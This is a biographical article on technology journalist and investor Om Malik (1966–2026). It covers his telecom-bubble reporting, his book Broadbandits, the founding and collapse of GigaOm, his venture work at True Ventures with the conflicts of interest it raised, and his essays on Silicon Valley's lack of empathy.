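# Om Malik: technology reporter, founder of GigaOm, investor and blogger (1966–2026)

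## Reporting on chips, networks and the telecom bubble, to 2006

Om Malik was an Indian-American technology reporter who founded GigaOm. He began it as a blog in 2001 and built it into a news, events and research company from 2006. Clay Risen wrote in the New York Times obituary, excerpted in Daring Fireball's *Om Malik, Whose Blog Shaped How Silicon Valley Saw Itself* (2026), that the dot-com crash had closed many of the publications that covered Silicon Valley, and that Malik was among the most prominent writers who filled the gap, mixing scoops with sharp opinions. He later became a partner at True Ventures, the venture capital firm that first funded GigaOm, and kept writing on his personal blog, On my Om. He died on June 24, 2026, at the age of 59, after what his family called "a long health journey with his heart" in a statement that Boing Boing's *Om Malik, 1966-2026* (2026) reprinted.

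Malik grew up in Delhi, in a home that had no telephone for years. The family made calls from a payphone, and incoming calls went to a house almost half a mile away, usually with news of a birth or a death. When his parents got their own line, the family held a puja, a Hindu religious ceremony, to mark it. Malik told this story in January 2024 to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, and said the lack of communication had shaped his view of the world. Much of his account of his early career comes from that conversation, Stratechery's *An Interview with Om Malik About Tech's History and Future*.

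He had already drifted into student writing by the time he took a chemistry degree at St. Stephen's College in 1986. He told Mitra (2007), in the eleven-part interview *Om Malik*, that his first job in journalism was at VP Fun, a youth magazine, where he covered music and college life. He freelanced for Delhi newspapers and magazines, then left for London and Eastern Europe. In London he bought a laptop, signed up with the online service CompuServe and read about ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet.

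Most biographies say Malik moved to New York in 1993, but he told Mitra it was 1992. He had come once for a couple of months, gone home when his grandmother died and then returned, which may explain the difference. He had some freelance work but no job. He wrote for India Abroad and India West, newspapers for Indian immigrants, started an events site called DesiParty.com in 1994, and helped found Masala magazine and the South Asian Journalists Association. He got into technology reporting through a job at Quick Nikkei News, a newswire owned by Japan's Nikkei group.

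### From Forbes.com to Business 2.0

Forbes was planning a website, and Malik pestered David Churbuck, who was to run it, for seven or eight months. Malik told Mitra that Churbuck finally agreed to a meeting and offered him a job about fifteen minutes into it. Malik joined the founding team of Forbes.com in late 1996 or early 1997 and left in late 1999 to become an investment manager at Hambrecht & Quist Asia Pacific, a venture capital firm. He told Mitra this was the first move he had made out of greed. He knew within three months that it was a mistake but stayed for eight months.

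Accounts of what Malik did next conflict. *Om Malik*, an interview in Riptide, an oral history of digital journalism from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, opens with a biographical note that says he moved to San Francisco in 2000 to join the magazine Business 2.0. In the interview itself, from 2013, Malik said he telephoned Jason Pontin, an editor at the technology magazine Red Herring, in July 2000, started there almost at once, stayed until it closed and then went to Business 2.0.

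Documents from the time support Malik's account. The listing for his 2003 book, *Broadbandits*, at the bookseller Powell's has two author notes. The earlier one places him at Red Herring from July 2000, and the later one places him at Business 2.0. In April 2003 the technology blog Techdirt was already calling him a former Red Herring writer, in *Post Mortem For Red Herring*. The dates still differ by a month, because he told Mitra that he had left the investment job in August 2000. So he moved from Hambrecht & Quist to Red Herring in the summer of 2000, and to Business 2.0 in 2003.

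His first article for Red Herring, as he remembered it, was about the bursting of the optical bubble and appeared some months before optical networking stocks collapsed. He moved back to New York after the attacks of September 2001 and watched the magazine shrink until it closed in February 2003. In the article that Techdirt discussed, he argued that it failed because technology had become mainstream and no longer needed an insider's guide. Ten years later, speaking to Riptide, he blamed managers who had made no plan for a downturn. Business 2.0 hired him within weeks of the closure, on condition that he return to San Francisco. He stayed until June 2006, when he left to work on GigaOm full time.

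### Chips upward, consequences downward

Malik credited his way of reporting to two of these jobs. Quick Nikkei News had assigned him to microcontrollers, the small chips that control appliances and machines, a beat he said nobody wanted. He moved up to memory chips, then processors, then whole computer systems, and finally the makers of network equipment, such as Cisco, 3Com and Bay Networks, learning each layer of the technology from the one beneath it. He told Stratechery that a reporter who understood the lower layers had an imperfect map of the next two to four years, because companies must buy or design chips well before they can sell what runs on them.

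Forbes taught Malik to look for the indirect effects of an event, three or four layers below the first, among consumers whom nobody had connected with it. If the price of oil rose, the obvious story was that car sales would fall, and a less obvious one was that tire sales would slow. The Forbes story, in Malik's telling, was that McDonald's would sell less because fewer people would be on the freeway. Jim Michaels, the magazine's veteran editor, also taught that a story that fits in a thousand words will fit in 500, and one that fits in 500 can be done in 200. Malik called it the best training a blogger could get.

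The two habits carry different risks. A reporter who understands chips and cables can see what will become possible, but not which company will profit or whether anyone will want the product. A chain of consequences becomes less likely to hold with each added step. If each of three steps held four times out of five, the conclusion would hold only about half the time. The McDonald's story holds only if drivers cut their trips rather than some other expense, and if enough McDonald's customers arrive by freeway.

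Malik's first broadband line, from the phone company Bell Atlantic, ran at 256 kilobits per second. He noticed that he used the internet more each time his connection got faster and whenever it stayed on. He concluded that each increase in bandwidth made room for a new class of online applications, just as Intel's processors had done for Windows software. *Remembering the graciousness of Om Malik* (Roush, 2026) quotes a tribute from Katie Fehrenbacher, who worked on the original GigaOm team and remembered him for "using his knowledge of the underlying infrastructure to predict how people would use it".

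### Broadbandits and the telecom bubble

The largest story he covered with this training was the telecom bubble, the overinvestment in telephone and data networks in the late 1990s and the collapse that followed. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened the American market to new competitors, and investors paid for them to build networks. Much of the argument for building relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Malik called this claim a myth in *Broadbandits: Inside the $750 Billion Telecom Heist*, which Wiley published in 2003.

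If traffic doubled every 100 days, as claimed, it would grow more than twelvefold in a year and about 2,000-fold in three years. If it doubled only once a year, it would grow eightfold in three years, and a network built for the faster growth would be almost empty.

Network companies spent over $100 billion on fiber-optic cable between 1998 and 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Companies installed 105 million miles of optical fiber in the United States from 1980 through 2001, more than 80 million of them after 1995, Rob Walker noted in his review of Malik's book in strategy+business' *Best Business Books 2003* (2003). Engineers meanwhile learned to send many wavelengths of light down a single strand, so each strand could carry far more traffic and the surplus grew. Much of the cable stayed "dark," or unused, in the ground.

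Vendor financing helped pay for the equipment. In this arrangement, a supplier lends to or invests in its customers, who spend the money on its products. Malik said Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone and optical equipment, had pioneered the practice.

In an invented example, a supplier lends a new phone company $100 million, and the phone company spends all of it on the supplier's switches, which cost $60 million to make. The supplier reports $100 million in sales and $40 million in profit, but the payment was its own loan coming back, and it has $60 million less cash than when it started. If the phone company finds subscribers and repays the loan, the profit is real. If it fails and repays only $10 million, the supplier writes off $90 million, and its profit becomes a $50 million loss. The supplier has also lost a customer, and its other borrowers are probably failing at the same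 time, since they all sell to the same market.

Lucent's revenue fell 69%, from $37.92 billion in 1999 to $11.80 billion in 2002, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Bad loans cannot explain the whole drop, because customers who had never borrowed from Lucent also stopped buying.

Malik told the story through people, with roughly a chapter for each disgraced company or fallen guru. His "fiber barons" included Bernie Ebbers of WorldCom, Gary Winnick of Global Crossing and Joe Nacchio of Qwest. In a pattern that recurs in these chapters, demand slows, a company sees that it will miss its quarterly forecast, and its accountants make up the difference. WorldCom, the biggest case, overstated its earnings by $9 billion, according to the estimate current in 2003. Global Crossing built an 85,000-mile network that went largely unused. It filed for bankruptcy in early 2002, after Winnick had sold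 $735 million worth of stock. Malik also criticized those who had talked up the shares, above all Jack Grubman, the telecom analyst at the brokerage Salomon Smith Barney.

In a passage reproduced in a blog post titled *Broadbandits* (2003), Malik counted over 100 bankrupt companies, about as many that had simply shut down, and as many as 600,000 telecom workers without a paycheck. He wrote that executives had urged their staff to put retirement savings into company stock while selling their own shares.

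Reviewers liked the storytelling more than the explanation. Steve Powers of the Mercury News found the book "fascinating and well-written" and thought that even readers who had never opened a stock market report would understand what had happened. Library Journal called it lively. Walker found it "spunky, noisy, and self-righteous", useful as an overview but too attached to what he called Villain Theory, the idea that a handful of very bad people had perverted the system. He noted that Malik called Enron, the energy company that had also traded bandwidth, "clueless" in one place but accused it of a "scam" in another. He also asked who the bandit was when a man sold his company to Qwest because he expected the bandwidth market to crumble, a decision Malik seemed to admire. Walker said the book drew mostly on published material, though the publisher advertised interviews with numerous insiders.

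Walker's objection is strong, and vendor financing is the best evidence for it. Nobody in the invented example has to lie, because a lender and a borrower who both believe that traffic will grow twelvefold in a year can both think the loan prudent. Global Crossing is harder for either side to explain. Andrew Odlyzko, a University of Minnesota researcher who also praised the book on its jacket, discussed the company in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a NANOG discussion among network engineers. He found that it had assumed traffic growth of 100% a year while the industry and the press talked of 1,000%. Its planners had not believed the myth, but the network still went largely unused. Malik documented a good deal of dishonesty, but dishonesty alone does not explain why so much cable went unused.

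### What Google did with the fiber

In August 2005, two years after the book came out, Malik reported in *Free wi-fi?*, a Business 2.0 article, that Google had spent a year quietly shopping for dark (unused) fiber from wholesalers such as AboveNet, at bargain prices that the telecom bankruptcies had made possible. He had noticed a job posting at Google and started calling his telecom contacts, as Bob Garfield recounted in WNYC Studios' *A Superhighway of One's Own*, a 2005 radio interview.

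He wrote that the motive was to save money. Google paid wholesalers as much as $60 a month for each megabit per second they carried between its servers and internet providers such as Comcast. At that rate, a steady flow of 10 gigabits per second would cost $600,000 a month, and video would need far more bandwidth. A company with its own network could instead "peer" with other networks, exchanging traffic directly without either side paying.

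Malik went further, speculating that Google might blanket American cities with free Wi-Fi and sell advertising based on each user's location. His evidence was one sponsored hotspot in San Francisco's Union Square and a startup, Feeva, that could locate Wi-Fi users. Techdirt was doubtful, replying in *Google As Your (Free) Broadband Provider?* (2005) that Google might have plenty of other reasons to want dark fiber. Techdirt's doubt was justified, since no free national Wi-Fi service followed. But Malik had also told Garfield that within five years Google would look very smart for having bought the cable, and this forecast held up. According to a Wall Street Journal article summarized in Datamation's *Rise of the Googlenet*, Google gained enough bargaining power to set aside the telecom companies' usual contracts and offer them its own on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

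By 2024 he had drawn a general lesson from the episode. He told Stratechery that without dark fiber Google would have had no network, and that without the network it would not have reached its later scale. That is probably too strong, because Google was rich by 2005 and could have paid more or built more slowly. The crash gave it cheap capacity when it needed it. Google and its users benefited, but the shareholders, lenders and employees Malik had written about in 2003 did not recover their losses.

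### The apology to John Doerr

Malik drew the other lesson from an article he called the worst thing he had ever written. In the article, published on Forbes.com, he mocked John Doerr, a venture capitalist at Kleiner Perkins, for describing the internet as "the largest legal creation of wealth in the history of the planet". In 2024 Malik said he still apologized to Doerr whenever they met, "because he was so right and I was so wrong". He said he had been thinking like a cynic with a narrow view of the world, who looked at where things stood rather than where they could go.

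In December 2000 Doerr regretted the line, saying it might be true but had perhaps drawn mercenaries to Silicon Valley, as Techdirt reported in *John Doerr Regrets Remark*. The following July he apologized in a speech and showed a slide with a corrected version, "the largest legal creation (and evaporation) of wealth", which a reader posted in MetaFilter's *I'm here today with something of an apology* (2001). By December 2005 he was talking about a boom again, as Techdirt reported with amusement in *No, No, No, I Mean This Time The Wealth Creation Will Stick* (2005).

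Malik was therefore harder on himself than the record warrants. Much of the wealth Doerr was praising in the late 1990s consisted of share prices, which did collapse. The mockery was a useful warning about the next three years, but it proved wrong over the next twenty, as Amazon and Google became some of the largest companies in the world. Malik remembered the 1990s as full of crooks and penny stocks, and he still expected journalists to be more skeptical than entrepreneurs, but he had come to distrust skepticism that ignored what might come later.

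## GigaOm from one-person blog to closed company, 2001–2015

GigaOm began as a website where Malik kept his résumé and copies of his articles. On December 13, 2001, about two months after moving back to New York, he reopened it as a blog with help from Ben Trott, co-creator of the blogging software Movable Type. He was still writing for Red Herring, a monthly, and talked to about 20 people a day. He told Mitra that much of what he heard was stale by the time the magazine came out, so he kept the bigger stories for print and put the smaller ones on the blog.

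A blog post could also be as long or short as the material required, and readers could reply at once. Most of the early readers were people Malik wrote about, and he tried out ideas for *Broadbandits* on them while writing the book. In *My 10 years of blogging* (2011) he counted 187 posts in 2002 and 2,685 in 2005, or more than seven a day. The 2005 posts averaged 160 words, so the format suited what he had learned at Forbes about saying things in 200 words.

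Malik liked the comments best of anything on his blog, but they kept crashing it. In a 2013 interview in the archive of WordPress, the free publishing software, he recalled that Movable Type could not handle the number of people commenting. He was trying an alternative called b2 when its developer gave it up. Matt Mullenweg, a young programmer in Texas, announced that he would continue the code as WordPress, and Malik asked for a copy. Mullenweg helped him move his whole site to a very early test version.

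Malik got a site that published faster and coped with the traffic, and Mullenweg provided technical support himself. In return, Malik used the software heavily, reported bugs and sent long lists of suggestions. He reckoned that one in 20 appeared in the product, about a year later. He also urged Mullenweg to move to San Francisco and introduced him to Toni Schneider, an entrepreneur Malik had met while reporting a story. Schneider became chief executive of Automattic, the company Mullenweg founded around WordPress. The introduction probably mattered more than the bug reports, since Malik credited the software's rise to a group of volunteer programmers and to its open code.

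### The check and the departure from Business 2.0

Schneider was also a partner at the newly formed True Ventures, and in April 2006 he told Malik to blog full time. The firm's partners gave Malik a $25,000 check on which they had written that he should use it to make his dreams come true. In *Om Joins True Full-Time!* (2014), Callaghan, one of those partners, wrote that they gave him the check at their office and heard his formal pitch later that week. True Ventures' *Remembering Our Friend Om Malik* (2026) puts the pitch first and the check at dinner the same night. In both accounts, he never cashed it. The company's starting money came from separate funding, which Malik described in *Its Time To Transition* (2006) as a "tiny amount" and the new fund's first investment.

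He had to write that announcement early because Valleywag, a Silicon Valley gossip site, had broken the news of his departure from Business 2.0. He said he was leaving because he had written about startups for years and wanted to know whether he could build one, and because he thought broadband was changing how people got information. He argued that one or two people could now run a profitable publication on a narrow subject, and cited Rafat Ali's paidContent, which covered the business of digital media, and Michael Arrington's TechCrunch, which covered startups. Malik gave up his staff job in June 2006 but agreed to keep writing a column for the magazine. He started full time at GigaOm on July 5 with one reporter, Katie Fehrenbacher, whom he had hired from Red Herring.

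### The first post about Twitter

Within ten days, at a San Francisco party, Noah Glass of the podcasting startup Odeo showed Malik a side project called Twttr. Malik wrote about it that night, he recalled in *A brief history of Twitter*. Co-founder Jack Dorsey later dated Twitter's public launch to that post of July 15, 2006, in a tweet that Malik reprinted in *Seven years of tweeting* (2013).

The post explained that users texted a short number and the service forwarded the message to a group of friends, with nothing to install. Malik found it addictive and annoying, and reported that it was "spreading like a virus". He disliked getting texts from friends late at night and having his replies end up on Twttr's website. He recommended small private groups, with settings for topics and privacy.

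Slate's *The First Blog Post About Twitter Got Pretty Much Everything Wrong* (2013) appeared in the week Twitter went public at a valuation of about $14 billion. Slate mocked the grammar and exclamation points in Malik's post, and above all his advice to retreat into private groups, since Twitter had grown large as a public network. The headline is too harsh on his reporting, because Slate granted that he had correctly identified the people and the origin of the idea and had noticed how fast it was spreading. His advice was wrong, but Slate noted that the founders did not understand what they had until months or years later.

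More time would have fixed the grammar and might have produced a proper comparison with Dodgeball, an older service that Malik mentioned only in passing. It probably would not have changed his advice, because nobody he could have called knew the answer. His readers also misjudged Twttr. One dismissed it as "Dodgeball-lite", and another complained that Odeo's staff spent their time at parties. By late 2011 Malik had posted 22,596 tweets. In *7 years later* (2013) he called his Twttr post a humbling reminder to expect to be wrong more often than right.

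### What GigaOm covered

Malik promised in *A brand new day* (2006) that the common thread would be broadband, "not the pipes, but the platform". Over the next few years the site's reporters extended this coverage to cloud computing, data analysis, clean energy and connected devices. Pascal-Emmanuel Gobry, a former technology reporter, wrote in The Week's *Goodbye, Gigaom* (2015) that he had gone to the news aggregator Techmeme for Silicon Valley gossip and to GigaOm for serious analysis of subjects that were easy to miss.

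The New York Times obituary, as Daring Fireball excerpted it, called GigaOm a must-read and credited Malik with spotting important companies early, such as the workplace messaging service Slack. It quoted a 2010 post in which he compared Google's Android phone software to Chinese food that leaves the eater "a tad empty" three hours later. It also recalled a 2013 television interview in which he saw "an air of amorality" in Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. In the same interview, he accused John Doerr, to whom he was still apologizing for the Forbes.com article, of trying to hijack the political process.

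In a tribute written within days of Malik's death, John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, added that Malik had been "right early, and right often". The Android post supports this only in part. Its criticism holds up as a judgment of taste but not as a sales forecast, since Android went on to run most of the world's smartphones. When GigaOm closed, Gruber (2015) searched his own archive and found that he had linked to the site only once in the previous six months, down from a couple of times a month in the past.

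### Advertising, events and research

GigaOm first sold advertising through a network, Federated Media, then moved to the publisher IDG in 2008, apparently for better terms. Advertisers paid for views, but its most viewed posts were not the ones GigaOm wanted to be known for. In *8 Years Later, the Blogging Goes On* (2009) Malik listed the ten most popular posts since 2006. The first was "5 Ways to SMS for Free", seven of the ten were about phones and gadgets, and two were lists of games.

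Malik had a heart attack in December 2007 and cut back his work. Paul Walborsky became chief executive in 2008, and the company decided that year to rely less on page views and more on subscriptions. The plan was for free articles to attract engineers, executives and investors with specialized interests, some of whom would pay to attend conferences such as Structure, on cloud computing, or to read research reports. The research service, GigaOm Pro, cost $299 a year in 2011. Gobry explained the low price as a bet on network effects, because subscribers were supposed to get access to a community of analysts as well as reports, and the community would become more valuable as it grew.

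At its low price, GigaOm needed a lot of subscribers. It claimed 10,000 in 2010, which would have brought in about $3 million a year if all of them had paid $299. A staff of 70, at an assumed $100,000 each, would have cost $7 million a year before rent or conference halls. Events, corporate customers and advertising had to make up the difference, and investors covered what they didn't.

| Date | Amount | Investors | Planned use |
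|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | $4.5 million | Alloy Ventures (lead), True Ventures, angel investors | Events, briefings and more blogs |
| October 2010 | $2.5 million | Alloy Ventures, True Ventures | GigaOm Pro and coverage in New York |
| May 2011 | $6 million | Reed Elsevier Ventures, Alloy Ventures, True Ventures | GigaOm Pro |
| February 2014 | $8 million | Shea Ventures (lead), True Ventures, Alloy Ventures, Reed Elsevier Ventures | Growth, mainly in research |

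Reports from the time confirm these amounts but disagree about the totals. *Blog Network Giga Omni Media Raises $4.5 Million Funding* (Ali, 2008) put the total after the first of these rounds at slightly above $6.5 million, so GigaOm had raised about $2 million before it. Adding the next two rounds gives $15 million, the figure in Silicon Valley Watcher's *GigaOm Raises $6m For PayWall* (2011). SiliconANGLE's *GigaOm Secures $2.5 Million in a Fourth Round of Financing* (2010) gave a total of $8.3 million, which is probably a little low. After the 2014 round, FinSMEs (2014) reported a total of over $22 million. TechCentral wrote in 2015 that GigaOm had raised about $40 million, perhaps confusing the money raised with the 2011 investors' valuation of the company, which was also about $40 million.

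In February 2012 GigaOm bought paidContent, whose founder had once badgered Malik to quit his magazine job. Malik told Riptide that he expected a renaissance in media, with new devices creating new ways to distribute the news. The Deccan Herald reported a price of about $5 million. The seller, Britain's Guardian Media Group, had paid about $30 million in 2008. If GigaOm paid in cash, the purchase used a third of the money it had raised by then. GigaOm folded paidContent into its main site in November 2013.

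Mathew Ingram, who covered media for GigaOm, said in CJR's *Exit interview* (2015) that the company had 12 people when he joined in 2010. By 2014 it had more than 70. About 22 of them were editors and writers at the end, when the site drew 6.4 million visitors a month.

### The closure

On February 20, 2014, Malik announced that he was leaving daily journalism to become a full partner at True Ventures, where he had been a part-time venture partner since 2008. He kept a seat on GigaOm's board. In *Joining True Ventures as a partner*, he credited his team with helping him do what every founder fears and craves, "creating a company that lives on without the founder".

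Walborsky resigned in September 2014, and Michael Rolnick succeeded him as chief executive. Rolnick talked about challenges and plans for growth, and Ingram told CJR that nobody had mentioned layoffs or cuts. On the afternoon of Monday, March 9, 2015, the staff got an hour's notice of a conference call, where Rolnick told them that GigaOm was closing and they had all lost their jobs. Reporters had been filing stories until then, and the company's Structure Data conference in New York was nine days away.

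According to a notice on its site, GigaOm could not pay its creditors in full, and they had rights to all its assets as collateral. The company did not plan to file for bankruptcy. ABI's *Gigaom Shuts Down, But Won’t File for Bankruptcy*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, took this to mean that the lenders were foreclosing. The New York Post identified the lender as Silicon Valley Bank, according to the Deccan Herald. Malik confirmed in *A statement about Gigaom* (2015) that lenders now controlled the assets, and put off any postmortem.

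Knowingly, an online publishing company, bought the GigaOm name, website and archive. The sale became public in late May, and Knowingly relaunched the site in August. The conferences restarted under a different company. Malik wrote of the sale that he'd had "no idea this was coming", in a post quoted in Initial Charge's *The Next Chapter* (2015).

### Why the company failed

GigaOm closed so suddenly because of its debt. Venture investors can wait years for a return, but a secured lender can take the assets once the borrower misses its payments. The company was short of money for a different reason. Ingram told Poynter (2015) that it had been losing money for eight years.

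GigaOm's losses also seem to have grown. The $15 million it had raised by May 2011 lasted from the company's start until the next round in February 2014, an average of about $165,000 a month. The $8 million from that round was gone in less than 13 months, an average of more than $600,000 a month. These figures are rough, because the company also had a loan of unknown size and may have used some of the new money to repay old debts.

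Ingram blamed research and events. He told CJR that research did not earn enough to support a business of GigaOm's size, and he told Poynter that conference ticket prices fell because so many other publishers had started holding conferences. As a writer defending the newsroom, he said the editorial side was not the problem, but he conceded that reporting earned less than research or events. Malik had been more optimistic about research a year earlier, saying in *Now that Gigaom is all grown up* (2014) that it was growing "at an astounding rate". They could both be right, since sales can grow quickly while costs grow faster.

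Weak advertising mattered less directly. Foremski (2015) argued in *New Media Disrupted* that online publishers could not earn more from good work than from bad, because advertisers paid the same for any click. GigaOm had reached much the same conclusion in 2008 and built its other businesses in response. Its audience would have been too small to rely on advertising anyway. Ingram said that 6 or 7 million monthly visitors would have put it among the market leaders a few years earlier, but by 2015 some rivals had 20 to 50 million. Citing Will Oremus of Slate, he added that GigaOm specialized in subjects, such as clean technology, that would never attract a mass readership.

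Danny Sullivan, of the trade site Search Engine Land, blamed venture capital, which commits a publisher to growing faster than its own income allows. Ingram partly agreed but pointed out that a publisher living on its own income grows slowly and often stays small. Malik came to share Sullivan's view. In *Ten Years Later* (2025), he wrote that chasing venture money had "pushed us in directions we didn't need to go" and that he had not been the best manager.

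Ingram's and Sullivan's explanations together fit the evidence best. GigaOm's research and events businesses brought in too little to support the company it had built with venture money, and the loan determined when the company closed. GigaOm never published accounts that would show which business fell further short. Malik noted in 2025 that Politico, Axios and The Atlantic all combined several sources of revenue, as GigaOm had tried to do. Two days after losing his job, Ingram still thought the model could work, though perhaps not well enough to justify the amount GigaOm had raised.

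## Investor at True Ventures and independent writer, 2008–2022

On December 28, 2007, Malik, then 41, had a heart attack and walked into a San Francisco hospital for treatment. He told GigaOm's readers on January 3, in a statement that Vator (2008) reprinted, and they left more than 800 comments. Malik smoked cigars, and his online icon included one. Paul Walborsky, who ran the business side of GigaOm, said Malik had to quit.

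Six years after his heart attack, Malik recalled spending three weeks in the hospital and taking up a mostly vegetarian diet on his doctor's advice, in a post that O'Hara quotes in *Making a Life Change, Om Malik's serious heart attack*. UCSF (2008), the university whose doctors had treated him, reported that he wrote on the first anniversary that the attack had changed his life "irrevocably", and for the better, because it made him re-examine his habits and priorities.

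In September 2008, Malik promoted Walborsky to chief executive and limited himself to two longer posts a day, far fewer than he had written in 2005. The heart attack probably sped up a change he had already begun. In *Evolving My Work Life*, he described an earlier plan to make the company less dependent on him, and he had hired both Walborsky and a managing editor, Carolyn Pritchard, in the summer of 2007.

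### Three roles at True Ventures

In the same post, Malik announced that he was joining True Ventures as a venture partner, a part-time role helping the firm find and advise companies. He said the work would take no time from GigaOm and would let him watch the venture business up close, perhaps as a first step toward a career in it. In *Om Malik joins True as Venture Partner*, Callaghan told founders that they would benefit from Malik's daily experience of building a company and his ability to spot trends.

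Malik became a full partner at True in 2014, and Callaghan wrote that Malik would give the firm most of his time. In his farewell to daily news, Malik (2014) described waking in the middle of the night to check whether he had missed a story, and called it an addiction.

Foremski (2014), who had known Malik for years, doubted the move in *I Don't Believe It*, writing that Malik "hates being a VC" and would never put his notebook away. Malik's eight months at Hambrecht & Quist gave some support to the first claim, but this time he stayed and was a full partner for six years. He also kept writing, as Foremski had predicted.

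In 2020 Malik became partner emeritus at True Ventures. The firm described the job as predicting technology trends and pushing the team toward "bigger and bolder" risks. After his death, his colleagues there wrote that he was seldom the first to speak and almost always held a different view from theirs.

### What he backed and how it ended

On his About page, Malik listed the companies he had worked with at True, including the ones that failed. He sat on the boards of some. For others, he attended board meetings as a non-voting observer or oversaw the firm's investment.

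| Company | Business | Malik's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialcast | Workplace collaboration software | Board member | VMware bought it in May 2011 |
| Narrative | Wearable cameras | Board member | Went out of business in mid-2016 |
| Storehouse | Visual storytelling | Board member | Square bought it in mid-2016 |
| TwinPrime | Wireless technology | Board member | Salesforce bought it in late 2016 |
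| Metamarkets | Data analysis for online advertising | Oversaw investment | Snap bought it in October 2017 |
| Projector | Data mining | Oversaw investment | Suspended operations |
| Veniam | Networks for moving objects | Board member | Nexar bought it |
| IntentionNet | Network infrastructure | Oversaw investment | Amazon bought it |

Apart from GigaOm, his past investments for True were in 16 companies. Other companies bought 11 of them, and Narrative and Projector failed. He gave no outcome for Callstats.io and Everywear Games, both based in Finland, and said only that he no longer held shares in the real estate company Opendoor.

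Malik gave no sale prices, so 11 sales out of 16 isn't necessarily an excellent record. A startup that takes $10 million from investors and sells for $4 million counts as sold, even though the investors lost most of their money. Venture firms also tend to earn most of their profit from a few very large successes, so even a count of profitable sales would be weak evidence of how well Malik invested.

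True's biography says he invested in networking and infrastructure, but that describes only about six of the 20 companies on his list, counting the four he was still working with but not GigaOm. The ones sold by 2014 mainly made software for offices, shops or phones. In a post written after GigaOm closed, Malik (2015) said he was excited by areas including new cloud and sensor platforms, visual computing and "augmented intelligence", his preferred name for AI that helps people with work they cannot or will not do. Narrative's wearable cameras combined sensors and images, but plausible technology was not enough to keep people buying them, and the company was out of business about a year after the post.

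He also invested his own money in Slack, in Sightglass, a San Francisco coffee company, and in Stoffa, which made menswear to measure.

### Reporting and investing at the same time

The 2008 appointment gave GigaOm's readers a reason to be wary of its coverage. True owned part of GigaOm and parts of startups that GigaOm might write about, and GigaOm's founder and best-known writer now also worked for True. An article could help one of the firm's companies or hurt a rival.

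In the post announcing the job, Malik said he would stop writing about True's companies. Until then he had mostly avoided them, and had disclosed the connection when he wrote about two, Automattic and Sphere. GigaOm's other writers would put a disclosure next to any mention of a company True had funded, and readers could find Malik's own interests on his profile page. GigaOm also let its writers invest in startups, but not in ones they covered, according to a New York Times report discussed in Poynter's *When it comes to disclosing potential conflicts of interest*.

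Criticism from 2008 is hard to find, and the readers who commented on his post congratulated him. Journalists asked harder questions in 2011, when Michael Arrington of TechCrunch started a $20 million venture fund. Time called Arrington's move "eerily similar" to Malik's and suggested that the industry had accepted Malik's cheerfully in part because he had fewer enemies. David Carr, the New York Times's media columnist, named Malik and the investor Fred Wilson as venture capitalists who "both publish and trade on information", in a passage quoted by Talking Biz News. Carr worried more about TechCrunch, a large site owned by AOL. Poynter noted that the New York Times Company also had a stake in True, and that the reporter who covered Arrington's fund had not known about it.

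The Los Angeles Times article *Are Silicon Valley tech bloggers truly objective?* (2012) criticized tech blogs for taking money from the people they cover. Its example was PandoDaily, a new site that had raised $2.5 million from 17 venture investors and firms. By then, GigaOm had raised far more from venture firms.

Malik does not seem to have answered Carr, so the 2008 rules are the nearest thing to a reply. They covered articles that mentioned True's companies, but not coverage of those companies' competitors or stories GigaOm might decide not to write. Carr's phrase also points to a problem for founders. A founder who described an unreleased product to Malik as an editor was also describing it to a member of a firm that might fund a competitor, and a disclosure to readers would not help.

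In Malik's favor, the complaint was about his position rather than a particular article. When he left GigaOm in 2014, Kara Swisher, who ran the competing site Re/code, praised its "standards and ethics" in a column that O'Hara excerpts in *Om Malik Makes a Transition from GigaOm to True Ventures*.

The conflict became simpler after he left the newsroom, because readers of his blog knew he was an investor. He listed his board seats there and noted when he had given up his shares, as with Slack. The New York Times obituary credited him with spotting Slack early, but he gave no date for his investment, so it is unclear whether he praised the company before he owned part of it. In an obituary quoted in *Om Malik, RIP* (Tsai, 2026), Ryan Merket wrote that decades of watching networks closely helped Malik see changes early, but that he could be "too close to the machine he covered".

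### On my Om

While he ran GigaOm, Malik used his personal blog, On my Om, to write about baseball, electronic music and shoes. After the company closed, the blog became his main outlet, alongside a column for Fast Company and an interview series, Pi.co. He wrote there about technology, photography and life. He tried to "write like a human", without jargon or the language of business schools.

Malik wrote On my Om alone and could ignore the news, while GigaOm had dozens of employees, daily deadlines and conferences to fill. Merket thought it was "less about scoops and more about judgment", with posts on health, memory and business cycles as well as technology. In form, On my Om was closer to the one-person blog of 2001, but it relied much more on what Malik already knew and thought than the early GigaOm, which had relied on what his sources told him.

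### The empathy vacuum

Malik's best-known essay from these years, "Silicon Valley Has an Empathy Vacuum," appeared in The New Yorker in late November 2016, a few weeks after the American presidential election. He had worked out much of it on his blog more than two years earlier.

In *With Big Data Comes Big Responsibility*, Malik (2014) responded to Facebook's experiments on its users' emotions. He argued that automation would displace workers as mechanization had, and that society, having failed to protect workers a century earlier, should now know better. He also asked whether a company able to influence emotions could "compromise the political process", a question that became urgent in 2016. He thought legislators and courts were not equipped to respond, so companies should hold themselves accountable and replace their terms of service with plain "Terms of Trust". One reader compared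 the idea to foxes minding chickens. In the same post, Malik wondered how long it would take for Wall Street's quarterly demands to push Facebook or Google into doing something unthinkable. A voluntary promise would not hold back that pressure if it was as strong as he feared.

That December, Facebook's "Year in Review" feature reminded Eric Meyer of his daughter's death earlier that year. Malik (2014) guessed that the software picked the posts with the most likes and comments. He suggested adding anthropologists to software teams and using more data, such as whether someone had been using a phone in a hospital, to recognize painful events. The second idea required the kind of location tracking that had alarmed him in July. Evan Selinger, a professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, replied that it would be better not to automate such personal choices at all, which would also avoid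 the extra tracking.

In the New Yorker essay, Malik extended the complaint from one feature to the whole industry. He argued that people in Silicon Valley lived in their own filter bubble, possibly worse than those on social networks, because inside it "people become numbers, algorithms become the rules". In the passages that SFist (2016) quoted, he said the people who wrote algorithms were not heartless but lacked "the texture of reality" outside their industry. As an example of the result, he cited Facebook's year-end videos, which had shown users pictures of dead relatives.

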